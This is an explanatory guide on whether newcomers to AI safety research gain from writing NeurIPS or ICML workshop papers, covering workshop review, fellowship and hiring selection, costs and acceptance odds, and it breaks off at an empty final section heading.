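# Workshop papers as a first credential in AI safety research

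## What a workshop paper is and why newcomers are told to write one

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. Two of the largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Each selects papers for a main program and also hosts workshops, which are one-day meetings on narrower subjects. Each workshop has its own organisers and reviewers, so a workshop paper has passed that workshop's review rather than the main conference's.

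Newcomers to AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, often hear that they should write a workshop paper first. The reasoning is that the main conference is hard for a beginner to get into, while a workshop is within reach and still carries a name that people choosing fellows and employees will recognise.

### How a workshop chooses its papers

A workshop starts as a proposal from a small group of researchers. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by workshop chairs Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, allows three pages for the plan, two for information about the organisers, and no more than eight organisers. The chairs consider whether the topic is important and fresh, who will speak, how experienced the team is and how much of the day goes to discussion. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 proposals, 454 of them valid, and accepted 102. At least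 two reviewers assessed each proposal. At ICML (2026), the two workshop chairs made the whole selection without external reviewers.

The NeurIPS figures give an acceptance rate of about 22% for workshops, not for the papers submitted to them. The chairs had scheduled those decisions for July 11, seven weeks before the suggested deadline for papers, so they were judging topics, speakers and organisers. Being one of the 102 accepted workshops therefore doesn't indicate how strict a workshop will be with the papers it later receives.

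After that the organisers, largely on their own, write a call for papers, recruit reviewers and decide what to accept. Zamzmi and colleagues ask them to recruit enough reviewers for every paper to get three reviews and for nobody to handle more than three papers, though a workshop may miss this target. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), a NeurIPS meeting on the internal workings of neural networks, asked anyone who had written a paper in the area to help review. *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, an ICML 2026 workshop, encourages its authors to volunteer as reviewers of other submissions. So a beginner may get comments from a leading specialist, or from someone who has written only one more paper than they have. The process is quick, since NeurIPS workshops must send every author a decision by September 29, a month after the suggested submission deadline.

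Workshops commonly accept papers of two lengths. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to nine, and AI-Native Academia, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on academic publishing, has the same limits. Nine pages is also the limit for a main-conference paper, while four pages is enough to report one experiment or an early result.

Most accepted papers become posters, which the authors stand beside and explain to anyone who stops. Organisers may also pick a few for short talks called spotlights. Actionable Interpretability, an ICML workshop, gave every accepted paper a poster and invited some authors to give spotlights. Even a poster can put a newcomer in front of a good part of a subfield. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, put attendance at the NeurIPS 2025 edition at over 600.

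### What non-archival status permits

Conferences publish their accepted papers in proceedings, the official record of the event. NeurIPS workshop papers are "non-archival", meaning they do not appear in the proceedings. Workshop organisers may still post them on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions.

This gives the author a large practical advantage, because the same work can still be submitted to a main conference. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) lets authors submit work they have also sent to a non-archival workshop, and it tells reviewers who recognise such a paper not to mention the workshop version. A newcomer can present four pages in December, collect comments, and submit a fuller paper to a main conference the following year.

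Papers also move from conferences to workshops. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS, and papers that the ICML main conference had already accepted. A workshop paper on a CV can therefore be a student's first four-page paper or a finished paper that has already passed a harder review. Other organisers are stricter. Zamzmi and colleagues rule out work that has already appeared at a machine learning conference, and *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* accepts previously published papers only if they come from other fields.

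A few workshops do publish an official record, so authors need to check. BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop, lists an archival track in its 2026 *Call for Papers*. NeurIPS treats any other archival submission by the same authors as prior work, and may reject a paper that adds too little to it. If a beginner puts a small result into an archival track, it could later count against the larger paper.

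### How the main conference differs

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, a rate of 24.52%. Newcomers compete for those places with established laboratories and with PhD students whose supervisors have been through the process many times.

Main-conference review is also heavier. NeurIPS recruited 20,518 reviewers for 2025, along with 1,663 area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers, and 199 senior area chairs above them. Authors submit a checklist with their paper, covering topics such as reproducibility and ethics. They reply in writing to the reviews and answer further questions, and then the reviewers and the area chair continue the discussion without them. The NeurIPS guidance doesn't require workshops to let authors reply or to add a second layer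 of chairs.

Main-conference review is also imperfect. The program chairs concede that recruiting reviewers on this scale brings in less experienced people and makes decisions noisier. Still, an accepted paper has had more scrutiny than a workshop is required to apply.

### The competition for places

Newcomers care about credentials because the usual ways into the field are crowded. Many people enter through a fellowship, a fixed-term program in which they do research under a mentor. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is among the more accessible. It is part-time and remote, lasts three months and takes 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in Fall 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects were accepted to at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Projects received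 between five and 249 applications each.

Full-time fellowships are harder to get into. MATS, which runs for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London, accepted about 5% of applicants for Summer 2026, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide on the forum LessWrong. *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis of that round's selection data, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, which is consistent with that estimate. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, says it typically accepts about 3% of applicants and that comparable programs accept between 1% and 5%.

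The AI company Anthropic had 32 places in the second cohort of its Fellows Program. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025) reports 2,000 applicants, and the *Roadmap* reports more than 2,000, so the acceptance rate was at most 1.6%. That figure may be out of date because the program has grown. Anthropic now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

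Beginners are still eligible to apply. SPAR does not require research experience and reports that many of its mentees have none. According to its *Summer 2026* page, MATS does not require experience in AI safety. But when a program has around 20 applicants for each place, eligibility alone is not enough, so applicants look for something that will make a stranger take their application seriously.

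### Who actually gives the advice

SPAR, one of the fellowships, advertises publications as something people get out of the program, which is different from telling them to write workshop papers. It says that its research "has been accepted at ICML and NeurIPS", without specifying main conference or workshop, and that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints (papers put online without peer review). In its call for Spring 2026, SPAR also describes the work that mentees and mentors produce as a "strong signal for future opportunities".

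SPAR gives different advice on how to get in. It recommends that technical applicants take ARENA, a hands-on course in AI safety engineering, and do independent research, for which replicating existing papers is a good start. It advises policy applicants to gather strong writing samples, perhaps by starting a blog, and nothing in this advice mentions workshops.

MATS similarly advertises more than 215 research publications over four years, while in its call for Autumn 2026 it seeks talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. Neither organisation appears to have told applicants publicly that they should write a workshop paper. But an applicant who sees publications advertised as a program's results could easily infer that the program requires them for entry.

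The explicit advice comes from individuals. *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, a LessWrong post, urges newcomers to submit to workshops or conferences and calls acceptance "a massive boost to your credibility". Much of its argument is that reviewers give technical comments a beginner would struggle to get elsewhere, so even a rejection is useful. It adds that accepted authors meet possible mentors at the event. Its claim that there is basically no downside seems too strong, since it leaves out the weeks of work behind a submission and assumes that volunteers with a month to review will be thorough.

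The *Roadmap* is more measured. It separates career capital from skills and contacts, and defines it as research output and lines on a CV, with output counting for much more. Among written outputs, it ranks a LessWrong post or a preprint lowest, an accepted conference paper higher, and a paper at a top conference such as NeurIPS or ICML highest. Workshop papers bring less career capital than main-conference papers because they are easier to get. The *Roadmap* recommends using part-time fellowships to get a first strong result, preferably a publication at a top conference. Both posts are informed opinion, and neither compares what happened to applicants with and without a workshop paper.

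### The argument, and the problem of signals

The advice to write a workshop paper makes sense only if the paper takes little effort to produce, selectors can quickly interpret it as a credential without reading it, and they count it in an applicant's favor.

The easiest reason to defend is that a workshop paper takes less time and money than a main-conference paper. Four pages on a preliminary result can be enough, the decision comes within weeks, and the author keeps the right to publish the work elsewhere. The total time and money a first paper takes still varies a great deal with the help available.

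The argument that a workshop paper is a legible credential is also fairly good. A mentor with 249 applications cannot read every applicant's code, but can read the word "NeurIPS" in a second. However, it was the workshop that accepted the paper, not the main conference. Selectors who know little about workshops may therefore give the paper too much credit, and those who know them well may want to ask which workshop it was.

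Whether selectors count a workshop paper is the least certain of the three. Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that they do not need published papers and that it cares much more about their ability to carry out research than about credentials. A workshop paper could still help there, as evidence that the applicant has completed a research project.

The first and last of these conditions are also in tension. A credential of this kind is a signal, an observable fact from which a selector infers an ability they cannot observe directly. It separates applicants only if weaker ones find it harder to get, so selectors learn very little from a credential that everyone can get.

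Suppose that 100 people apply for a fellowship and 20 of them would do good research. Of those 20, 16 have a workshop paper, as do 16 of the other 80. A selector who considers only the 32 applicants with papers raises the chance of picking someone who would do good research from 20% to 50%.

If workshop papers become much easier to get, 90% of the strong applicants and 70% of the others might have one. Of the 74 people with a paper, 18 would be strong, which is 24%, barely above the 20% among all 100 applicants. But only 2 of the 26 people without a paper would be strong, so an applicant might still need one to avoid looking worse than most applicants.

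A credential that takes little effort to earn can still be informative if it is much harder for weak applicants to earn than for strong ones. A paper that a capable beginner could finish in a few months of evenings, but a weak one could not finish at all, would be both manageable and informative. How close workshop papers come to that depends partly on how many poor submissions reviewers reject. It also depends on how much of the work the applicant did, since a mentor, a co-author or a language model can do much of it.

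## How to get a first workshop paper: route, venue and cost

### Choosing what to publish

In a September 2025 guide for newcomers, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, compares four ways to publish a small project: a blog post, a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. He thinks blog posts are a fine place to start, but says a preprint is much more legible and takes little extra work to make from a good blog post. He puts the bar for workshops much lower than for conferences, and thinks people generally overestimate what a preprint or workshop paper requires. He considers it enough for the author to have learned something interesting from the project.

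The author of *The leaky AI safety pipeline* strongly disagrees about blog posts and preprints, because neither brings comments from expert reviewers.

Nanda has doubts about peer review, citing a NeurIPS experiment in which an independent committee would have rejected half of the papers selected for spotlights. But the experiment is evidence about reviewers' decisions, and a reviewer who makes a questionable decision can still write useful comments.

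A better reason for doubt is that workshop reviewers have little time and little contact with authors. Agents in the Wild (2026), an ICML workshop on the safety and security of AI agents, had two weeks between its submission deadline and its decisions. Actionable Interpretability had no rebuttal phase, so authors could not correct a reviewer's misreading. The organisers of Parallel Time, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop outside AI safety, promise to meet the NeurIPS targets for reviews per paper and papers per reviewer with a committee of just over 40. Those targets require about as many reviewers as papers, so the committee could cover about 40 submissions. The first Agents in the Wild workshop received 235, and so new a subject is unlikely to have that many specialists available to review within two weeks.

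Reviewers also see a project when it is nearly over, too late to suggest a better research question, so their comments are most useful to someone who has nobody else to ask. Most authors don't have to choose between a workshop and a preprint, since a non-archival workshop usually allows both.

Posting a preprint on arXiv, the free server that hosts most machine learning preprints, has become harder since Nanda wrote his guide. Jones (2026) reports that since January 21, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Before that, an email address at a reputable university or research institution was enough. The change mostly affects students, because independent researchers had no such address to begin with. The simplest solution is to have a co-author who has already posted in the same section submit the paper.

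*Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section takes literature reviews and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, so a first project of either kind can't start there. Acceptance at a workshop may not satisfy this rule. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* describes a one-year arXiv ban for authors who leave in signs of unchecked AI text, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes. After the ban, each of their papers must pass peer review before arXiv will take it.

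### Working alone or in a team

A facilitator of the technical AI safety course at BlueDot, which teaches newcomers online, argues on LessWrong that nobody should write a first paper alone, and recommends joining SPAR or another part-time fellowship. A mentor can suggest a problem that is worth solving and solvable, which a beginner usually can't judge. Teammates notice within days that someone is repeating old work or trying something that won't succeed, while a person working alone may find out only when a friend reads the draft. Teammates also supply missing skills, and weekly meetings make it harder to abandon the project when it gets stuck.

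The facilitator adds that papers with one or two authors were very rare at NeurIPS 2025 and that most had four or more. This is weaker evidence, because we can't tell whether solo authors do badly without knowing how many submitted. It also concerns the main conference, and a short workshop paper is easier for one person to manage than a full paper there.

Fellowships also offer an audience that doesn't depend on reviewers. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a virtual Demo Day where mentees present their work to AI safety organisations, with $7,000 in prizes the previous year.

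The *Leaky* post describes getting a first AI security paper into a workshop at ACNS 2026, a conference on cryptography and network security, with one collaborator and no fellowship. The work took about eight months: two weeks to check that the idea was feasible, four months to build the system and collect results, and another four months to write the paper, with some strategic mistakes during the writing.

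So a fellowship isn't strictly necessary, but this case is not a reason to work alone, which the author also advises against. The author estimates that explaining one's thinking to a committed collaborator gives about 80% of the calibration a mentor would provide, and regrets not having emailed the researchers whose papers the project built on. This account also comes from someone who succeeded. The author reports that very few of roughly a dozen friends who had taken BlueDot courses went on to publish peer-reviewed technical safety work, and that those who gave up on research blamed a lack of mentorship and guidance, which is consistent with the facilitator's warning.

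The eight months are also a poor guide to how long a NeurIPS or ICML workshop paper takes, because the author was writing something closer to a small conference paper. The workshop, SiMLA, allows up to 20 pages, publishes formal proceedings and bars parallel submission of the same work to another venue with proceedings.

Many people won't get the fellowship the facilitator recommends, but they could ask a researcher to supervise them directly. The facilitator expects this to work less well on average, because the mentor gives one to three hours a week and the newcomer does nearly everything else. The *Leaky* author is keener on it and suggests offering a simple extension or comparison study to researchers whose paper one likes, preferably ones who aren't famous.

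A sensible plan is to apply to several fellowship projects and do small pieces of work in the meantime. Nanda recommends spending a few weeks on projects that last one to five days each. The facilitator thinks solo projects are fine up to about two weeks but become risky at a month, so anyone whose project is still growing by then should look for a collaborator before doing more.

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher, so a selector will read a first-author paper differently from one on which the applicant is fourth of six. The *Leaky* author sees no special merit in sole authorship and would rather have collaborators. Nanda thinks first-author papers at top conferences can meaningfully help a career, especially the first one or two. A team of three equally busy fellows should agree early on the author order and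 what would change it, because this is much harder to discuss just before a deadline.

### Finding a workshop that fits

Each large conference has a new set of workshops every year, and the official list is the place to start. NeurIPS warns that unofficial lists are unreliable. Its own list for December 2026 has 48 workshops in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta, so the choice of topic can determine which continent the workshop is on. For example, the third Agents in the Wild workshop and Interpretability as a Science are in Sydney, Foundations of Language Model Security is in Paris, and a workshop on whether language models can reliably judge other models' output is in Atlanta.

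The call for papers shows what the organisers want. For its NeurIPS edition, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked authors to argue convincingly that their work helps people understand neural networks through the networks' internal states. A study that looked only at a model's answers would not have fit, however careful it was. Agents in the Wild covers more topics, including security, interpretability, benchmarks and governance. A test of whether a web-browsing agent obeys instructions hidden on a page would fit easily.

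A short-paper track is a good place for beginners to submit. Agents in the Wild created its four-page track partly for researchers outside the usual conference circuit, and invites modest theoretical results, follow-up experiments and fresh perspectives on existing work. A replication of a published result with one new experiment roughly fits that description. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, has required all its workshops to take submissions of three to five pages since 2025, according to the organisers of the AI for Peace Workshop.

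Zamzmi and colleagues bar NeurIPS workshop organisers from submitting to their own workshops, along with anyone who has a personal conflict of interest with them, such as their PhD students. In a small field, a newcomer's mentor may well be organising the most suitable workshop, so it is worth asking the mentor before writing a paper for it.

### Submitting the paper

Workshop submission windows can be short. For the ICML 2026 edition of Agents in the Wild, the organisers posted the call and opened submissions on April 10, then closed them on May 1. Three weeks is enough to write up a finished project but hardly enough to do one, so newcomers should begin the research well before the call appears, using the previous year's call as a guide.

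The first task is to create an OpenReview profile. The organisers told authors to do this at least two weeks before the deadline, which meant by April 17. A beginner who first opened the site on the last evening could have been unable to submit a finished paper.

Authors had to use the ICML style file, which works only with the typesetting program LaTeX, and keep to the usual limits of nine or four pages, excluding references and supplementary material. The organisers could desk-reject papers that broke these rules, which means turning them down without sending them to reviewers.

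Review was double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. Authors had to remove their names from the paper and any linked material, including code. Linking to a personal GitHub page is an easy mistake, and it could also get a paper desk-rejected.

The organisers allowed AI assistance but banned AI-generated papers, and required the writing and analysis to be primarily human. They didn't say exactly where assistance ends. An author who can explain every experiment and wrote the argument personally should be safe.

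Decisions were due on May 15 and final versions on June 15, so accepted authors had a month to act on the reviewers' comments. The organisers make accepted papers public but keep rejected papers and all reviews private, so a rejection leaves no public record for a future employer to find.

### Using the same work again

Agents in the Wild is non-archival, but an author submitting the same paper elsewhere still has to check the other venue's rules. ICML limits main-conference submissions to eight pages and automatically rejects papers in the wrong format, so an author would have to cut a page from a nine-page workshop paper before submitting it there. Sci4DL, an ICLR 2026 workshop on the scientific study of deep learning, accepted papers still under review elsewhere, but asked for new results if another conference, journal or workshop had already accepted the work.

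A rejected paper can go to the next conference's workshops. In 2026, an author who heard from ICML workshops on May 15 had 15 weeks until August 29, the submission date NeurIPS suggested for workshop papers. The next step depends on the reviews. If reviewers thought the paper was off topic, submitting it to a different workshop may be enough. If they doubted the evidence, the author should run the missing experiment or make a smaller claim. If they misunderstood the main point, the writing is probably at fault, since the reviewer has spent perhaps an hour on a project the author has worked on for months.

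### Paying to attend

An accepted author normally has to present the paper in person, and the organisers seldom pay. ICML did not support virtual workshops in 2026, though it asked organisers to put their content online for people who could not travel. It gave each workshop five free registrations, which organisers usually pass on to their main speakers. Zamzmi and colleagues allow each NeurIPS workshop at most one hour of remote presentation, and only for unforeseen emergencies. SiMLA requires authors to guarantee that someone will present the paper.

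Authors have to find the money for registration, flights, a hotel and perhaps a visa. For a student flying to Sydney or Seoul, the trip may well cost more than the research. A team can save money by sending one person, but the others then miss the chance to meet possible mentors, which is a large part of the attraction. It helps newcomers to ask their university or fellowship about travel money before they submit.

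The decision date also matters to anyone who needs a visa to attend. Agents in the Wild promised decisions eight weeks before the ICML workshops in Seoul, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop scheduled its decisions for June 12, only four weeks before, which might not be enough time to get a visa.

### Counting the hours and the odds

The BlueDot facilitator estimates that a fellow works about 15 hours a week for three to five months, which comes to between 200 and 325 hours.

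The facilitator estimates that a paper takes someone working alone about six months full-time, or roughly 1,000 hours. The estimate is based on a typical NeurIPS paper with four authors, where a senior scientist works two to five hours a week and three others each work 15 to 20 hours a week for about four months. That comes to between 800 and 1,100 hours. Working in a team reduces each person's hours, but the total stays about the same. A four-page workshop paper should take far less time than a main-conference paper like this, although nobody seems to have measured how much less.

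Most of those hours go into research that a newcomer might want to do anyway, for the skills or the result. The credential itself adds only the time it takes to turn finished work into a submission. If cutting a long blog post to four pages, redrawing the figures and anonymising the code takes 30 hours, someone with a finished project should weigh roughly those 30 hours against the benefits of a workshop paper. Someone who would start a project purely to get the credential should count all 200 to 325 hours. The 30-hour figure is only an illustration and could be far too low, since the *Leaky* author spent four months writing.

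The other unknown is the chance of acceptance. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it is 25% at each workshop. If the decisions were independent, an author who submitted to two workshops would have a 44% chance of at least one acceptance, because the chance of two rejections is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. With three workshops, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 58%.

Those figures are too optimistic for a single paper submitted repeatedly. If the experiment has a serious flaw, the second set of reviewers will probably notice it too. If half of all papers are sound and have a 45% chance of acceptance at every workshop, while the other half are flawed and have a 5% chance, the average is still 25%, but resubmitting helps less.

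| Workshops tried | Chance of at least one acceptance if decisions are independent | Chance if half the papers are sound and half are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 40% |
| 3 | 58% | 49% |

Each rejection makes it more likely that the paper is flawed. In this example, the chance of acceptance on the next attempt falls to 20% after one rejection and 15% after two. Fixing the actual flaw can raise it again. Submitting the same PDF a third time takes almost no effort, so it may still be worth doing, but another 30 hours of polishing would be better spent on a new experiment.

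## How much fellowships, employers and PhD programs count it

Whether a workshop paper is worth those hours depends on how much it improves an applicant's chances. The best evidence would be a comparison of otherwise similar applicants with and without one, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for fellowships, jobs or PhD programs.

Such a study would need a lot of applicants. Suppose a workshop paper raised the chance of getting into a fellowship from 5% to 7.5%, a large benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 1,500 applicants with a paper and 1,500 without. MATS had about 2,200 applicants in total for Summer 2026. The available evidence is much weaker and consists mostly of selectors describing what they want and successful applicants describing how they got in.

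### Fellowships

The *Roadmap* ranks workshop papers below main-conference papers and says that being first author brings more career capital. It also estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted to a full-time, paid, in-person fellowship has at least one first-author paper at the main venue of a top machine learning conference, or an equivalent achievement. If so, an applicant whose only achievement is a workshop paper has a weaker record than the typical person accepted.

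However, the "equivalent achievement" in this estimate could be several years of good engineering work, and up to half of entrants could have achieved less than the median entrant. The estimate also covers only people who got in, so we can't tell how much the papers helped without knowing how many rejected applicants had similar ones.

MATS's own advice is more relaxed. *How to get into MATS* lists publications, blog posts and open-source projects as ways to show research ability, without ranking them. For its empirical track, the largest, MATS wants people who can design and run experiments on language models and explain why the work reduces risk as well as why it might get published. A program that wants many applicants has a reason to sound welcoming, but MATS's selection process does give people several ways to show ability without a paper. For Winter 2027, MATS first asked for applicants'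 background and short written answers, then gave empirical applicants tests of research taste and technical skill. Mentors then reviewed applications to their own research areas, called "streams", and ranked the people they wanted.

The most detailed figures come from the unsigned analysis of MATS selection data that gave the total of 2,200 applicants. It is dated May 10, 2026, but its origin is unconfirmed because it is not on MATS's website and no MATS page seems to link to it. Its account of the selection stages broadly matches MATS's, so whoever produced it probably had real data, but the figures are still provisional.

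*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes how MATS scored the Summer 2026 applications. A language model graded them against rubrics. For the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Research skills counted in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, at 85% if it was adjacent and at 60% if it was distant.

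Suppose the rubric marks each part out of ten, and two applicants both get 8 for research. That score adds 4 points to the total if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, but only 2.4 if it is distant. The second applicant would need about 4.6 more marks for technical execution to make up the difference. A modest workshop paper on a mentor's own subject could therefore count for more than a stronger paper on an unrelated one. An older account, *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, also suggests that relevance matters. Mentors asked its author mostly about a benchmark for unlearning and evaluations of AI autonomy, and showed little interest in a survey paper on AI deception.

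*Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis, found that reviewers' scores for publication record were the strongest predictor of which fellows would publish after the program. Its overview calls publication record the most consistent signal across cohorts, but there were only two cohorts, of 21 and 87 fellows, and the larger one had had only about six months to publish. The result is also unsurprising, since people who have published before tend to publish again, and the analysis doesn't separate workshop papers from other publications.

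A fellowship may care more about how well people work during the program. No feature in the application data strongly predicts mentors' ratings in all three cohorts the analysis covers. In the overview, application features explain at most about 25% of the variation in ratings, but in the detailed results they explain 8% for one cohort, 34% for the next and 26% for the last. Each of these three figures is based on 55 to 67 fellows.

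Even the 34% is probably too high, because a statistical model fitted to so few people will explain some of the variation by luck. With 67 fellows and seven irrelevant features, it would explain about 11% on average. But mentors could rate only people MATS had admitted, and those admitted without papers presumably had other strengths. Papers may therefore look less informative among fellows than they would among all applicants.

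In the MATS data, scores on a general coding test predicted admission but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. A workshop paper could likewise help someone get admitted even if it is a weak predictor of how well they will do.

Some applicants get into fellowships without a workshop paper. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how its author won a place in the OpenAI safety team's stream for Autumn 2026 with no machine learning experience on their CV. They did have a first-author preprint on automated planning and two mathematics papers, one of them accepted by a journal. Eight other streams and two other fellowships turned them down. The author thinks an application essay was the main reason they got the interview.

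An applicant who blogs as yeedrag had a first-author engineering conference paper on a subject outside AI safety. SPAR and two in-person fellowships, Astra and ERA, made offers, while MATS rejected the applicant after a work test. Astra's process included a five-hour exercise in which applicants formed hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a presentation. Both applicants had already done research, so their success is a poor guide to a complete beginner's chances.

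Standards also vary between programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* page says past fellows have included undergraduates and high-school students who wanted to find out whether research suited them. LASR Labs, a full-time program in London, lists a best-paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop among its recent highlights, alongside three NeurIPS main-conference papers. So at least one fellowship counts workshop success as an achievement, although a best-paper award is much rarer than an acceptance.

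### Employers

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government organisations. John Teichman conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work.

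The main finding is that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones, so they can't risk hiring the wrong person. They most value having worked with a candidate directly, or hearing from a trusted colleague whose standards they know. MATS says this gives far richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Generic references from professors count for little, because professors tend to praise all their students.

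MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since mentors in its program get to know fellows and can then recommend them. MATS also doesn't report how many of the 23 people held each view. But the reasoning is plausible, because someone who has worked with a candidate for three months knows how they reacted when an experiment failed and how much help they needed, which a published paper rarely includes.

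Even three months may be too short to assess someone. Some of the organisations told MATS that fellowship projects often don't reveal whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. An employer reading a workshop paper from such a project would have the same difficulty and less information.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts more emphasis on public work. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises a survey of 38 people who run organisations in the field. Respondents strongly encouraged applicants to publish their work to show employers that they are capable and proactive. The examples include projects, blog posts, comments and videos, but not workshop papers.

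Barnes doesn't say how many respondents gave this advice, and the survey covered operations and policy jobs as well as research. The advice supports doing work in public more than peer review. For someone applying to a communications or operations job, a useful tool or a clear series of posts may be better evidence than a four-page interpretability paper.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that employers want a strong track record, which can come from years of experience or "a few impressive projects". It mentions publications only in its profile of a research lead, who is expected to be a recognised expert already, and a first workshop paper falls far short of that. The article is a rough guide to what any one employer wants, because BlueDot built the profiles by combining what different organisations said and also uses the article to promote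 its own course.

Some jobs depend on experience that a workshop paper can't provide. The MATS interviews distinguish safety researchers at the leading AI companies from the engineers who build safety measures into products. Companies often fill the engineering jobs with existing staff, who already know the codebase. For governance jobs, the interviewees most wanted policy knowledge and direct experience of government.

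Nanda's account of hiring in interpretability is more favourable to papers. He describes hiring managers as making a bet with little information, while each applicant tries to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, and he thinks applicants can best provide it by doing good research and sharing it publicly. If the research is strong enough, interviews may only need to confirm that the applicant can code and run experiments, and that there are no obvious problems.

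He also says that interpretability researchers care less about peer review than researchers in most academic fields. On this view, one who reads an applicant's paper will judge it mainly by the experiments, and the workshop's acceptance will add little. Acceptance should matter more to someone who doesn't have time to read the paper or doesn't know the subject.

### How a paper can lead to a reference

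Nanda values both trusted references and public research, which often help at different stages. A newcomer who hasn't worked with anyone in the field can't provide a trusted reference, but they can show a paper to a possible mentor. If the mentor takes them on and the project goes well, they will have a reference for the next application. Nanda also advises people looking for a mentor to have public work that shows they can do research.

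A made-up example shows why a paper and a trusted reference can both matter. Suppose an applicant has a 5% chance of an interview and a 20% chance of an offer after an interview, or 1% overall. A paper that raises the chance of an interview to 15% raises the overall chance to 3%, even if it has no effect after that. A reference that raises the chance of an offer after an interview to 60% also raises the overall chance to 3%. Together they raise it to 9%. A hiring manager could truthfully say that the reference decided the outcome, even though the applicant might never have got an interview without the paper.

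A paper and a recommendation often come from the same project. The professor who supervised yeedrag's conference paper was also a reference for the fellowship applications, so it is hard to tell how much of yeedrag's success came from the paper and how much from the recommendation.

Fellowships rely on mentors' opinions too. About 75% of MATS fellows continue into a funded extension of six to 12 months. To choose them, MATS asks for the mentor's endorsement and has reviewers assess the fellow's work from the first 12 weeks without knowing whose it is (MATS, 2026). Anthropic doesn't require its fellows to have published before, and over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time. Anthropic had months to watch them work, so their publications were probably a minor part of what it knew about them.

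The only direct report of a workshop paper helping someone get a job comes from a 2024 MATS survey, in which an alumnus said that the skills they built and the workshop paper they produced in the program led directly to a job in AI alignment. The survey had 72 respondents, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programs. When MATS asked how the program had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned legible career capital, which could include a paper but also the MATS name.

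The unsigned analysis reports similar answers from a later MATS alumni survey, which had 123 respondents in the third quarter of 2025. Respondents mentioned improved skills most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The analysis wrongly concludes that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials. Alumni who had done well were more likely to answer, and respondents were guessing at what had helped them.

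At the end of the Summer 2023 program, 75% of MATS fellows called their publication record an obstacle to a successful career in alignment. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that over 60% of the next cohort said the same at the end of their program. It was still the most common obstacle, though fewer fellows named it than at the start of the program.

These figures show what fellows believed, and the fellows may have overestimated how much employers cared. Their mentors saw other obstacles. Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what each of 56 fellows could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Mentors thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. So mentors thought at least 20 fellows could write such a paper but didn't expect them to get such an offer.

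### PhD programs

There is little evidence on PhD admissions, and none of it deals directly with workshop papers. No faculty or departments seem to have publicly explained in 2025 or 2026 how they weigh a workshop paper against a main-conference paper or a preprint.

Older advice suggests that publications in general matter at the most competitive programs. In a guide for applicants to top programs, the machine learning researcher Dettmers (2018) assumes that they probably already have at least one publication. In a separate guide to choosing a graduate school, Dettmers complains that even undergraduates now have to think about how many papers they have. This is one researcher's view, and it doesn't settle whether a workshop paper would count as a publication.

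Admissions research from another field suggests that references are important here too. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) studied applications to economics PhD programs from 2013 to 2019. A score that combined subjective ratings with features of the recommendation letters mattered more for admission than scores on the GRE, a standardised test. Letters from people who wrote several were more influential and more informative than letters from people who wrote only one.

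This resembles what employers told MATS about trusting people whose standards they know. But economics applicants don't usually submit papers to machine learning workshops, and the comparison with test scores doesn't measure the value of publications. If the result carries over to machine learning, part of the benefit of a workshop paper would come from writing it with a professor who recommends students regularly and can describe what the applicant did.

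Professors who publish at NeurIPS or ICML are unlikely to mistake a workshop paper for a main-conference paper. The CV should give the workshop's name and the author order, and the applicant should be ready to discuss the experiments. Someone considering writing a workshop paper mainly for PhD applications could ask a few possible supervisors how much they would count it before spending months on the project.

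## When the credential misleads: mass submissions, paid programs and paper-chasing

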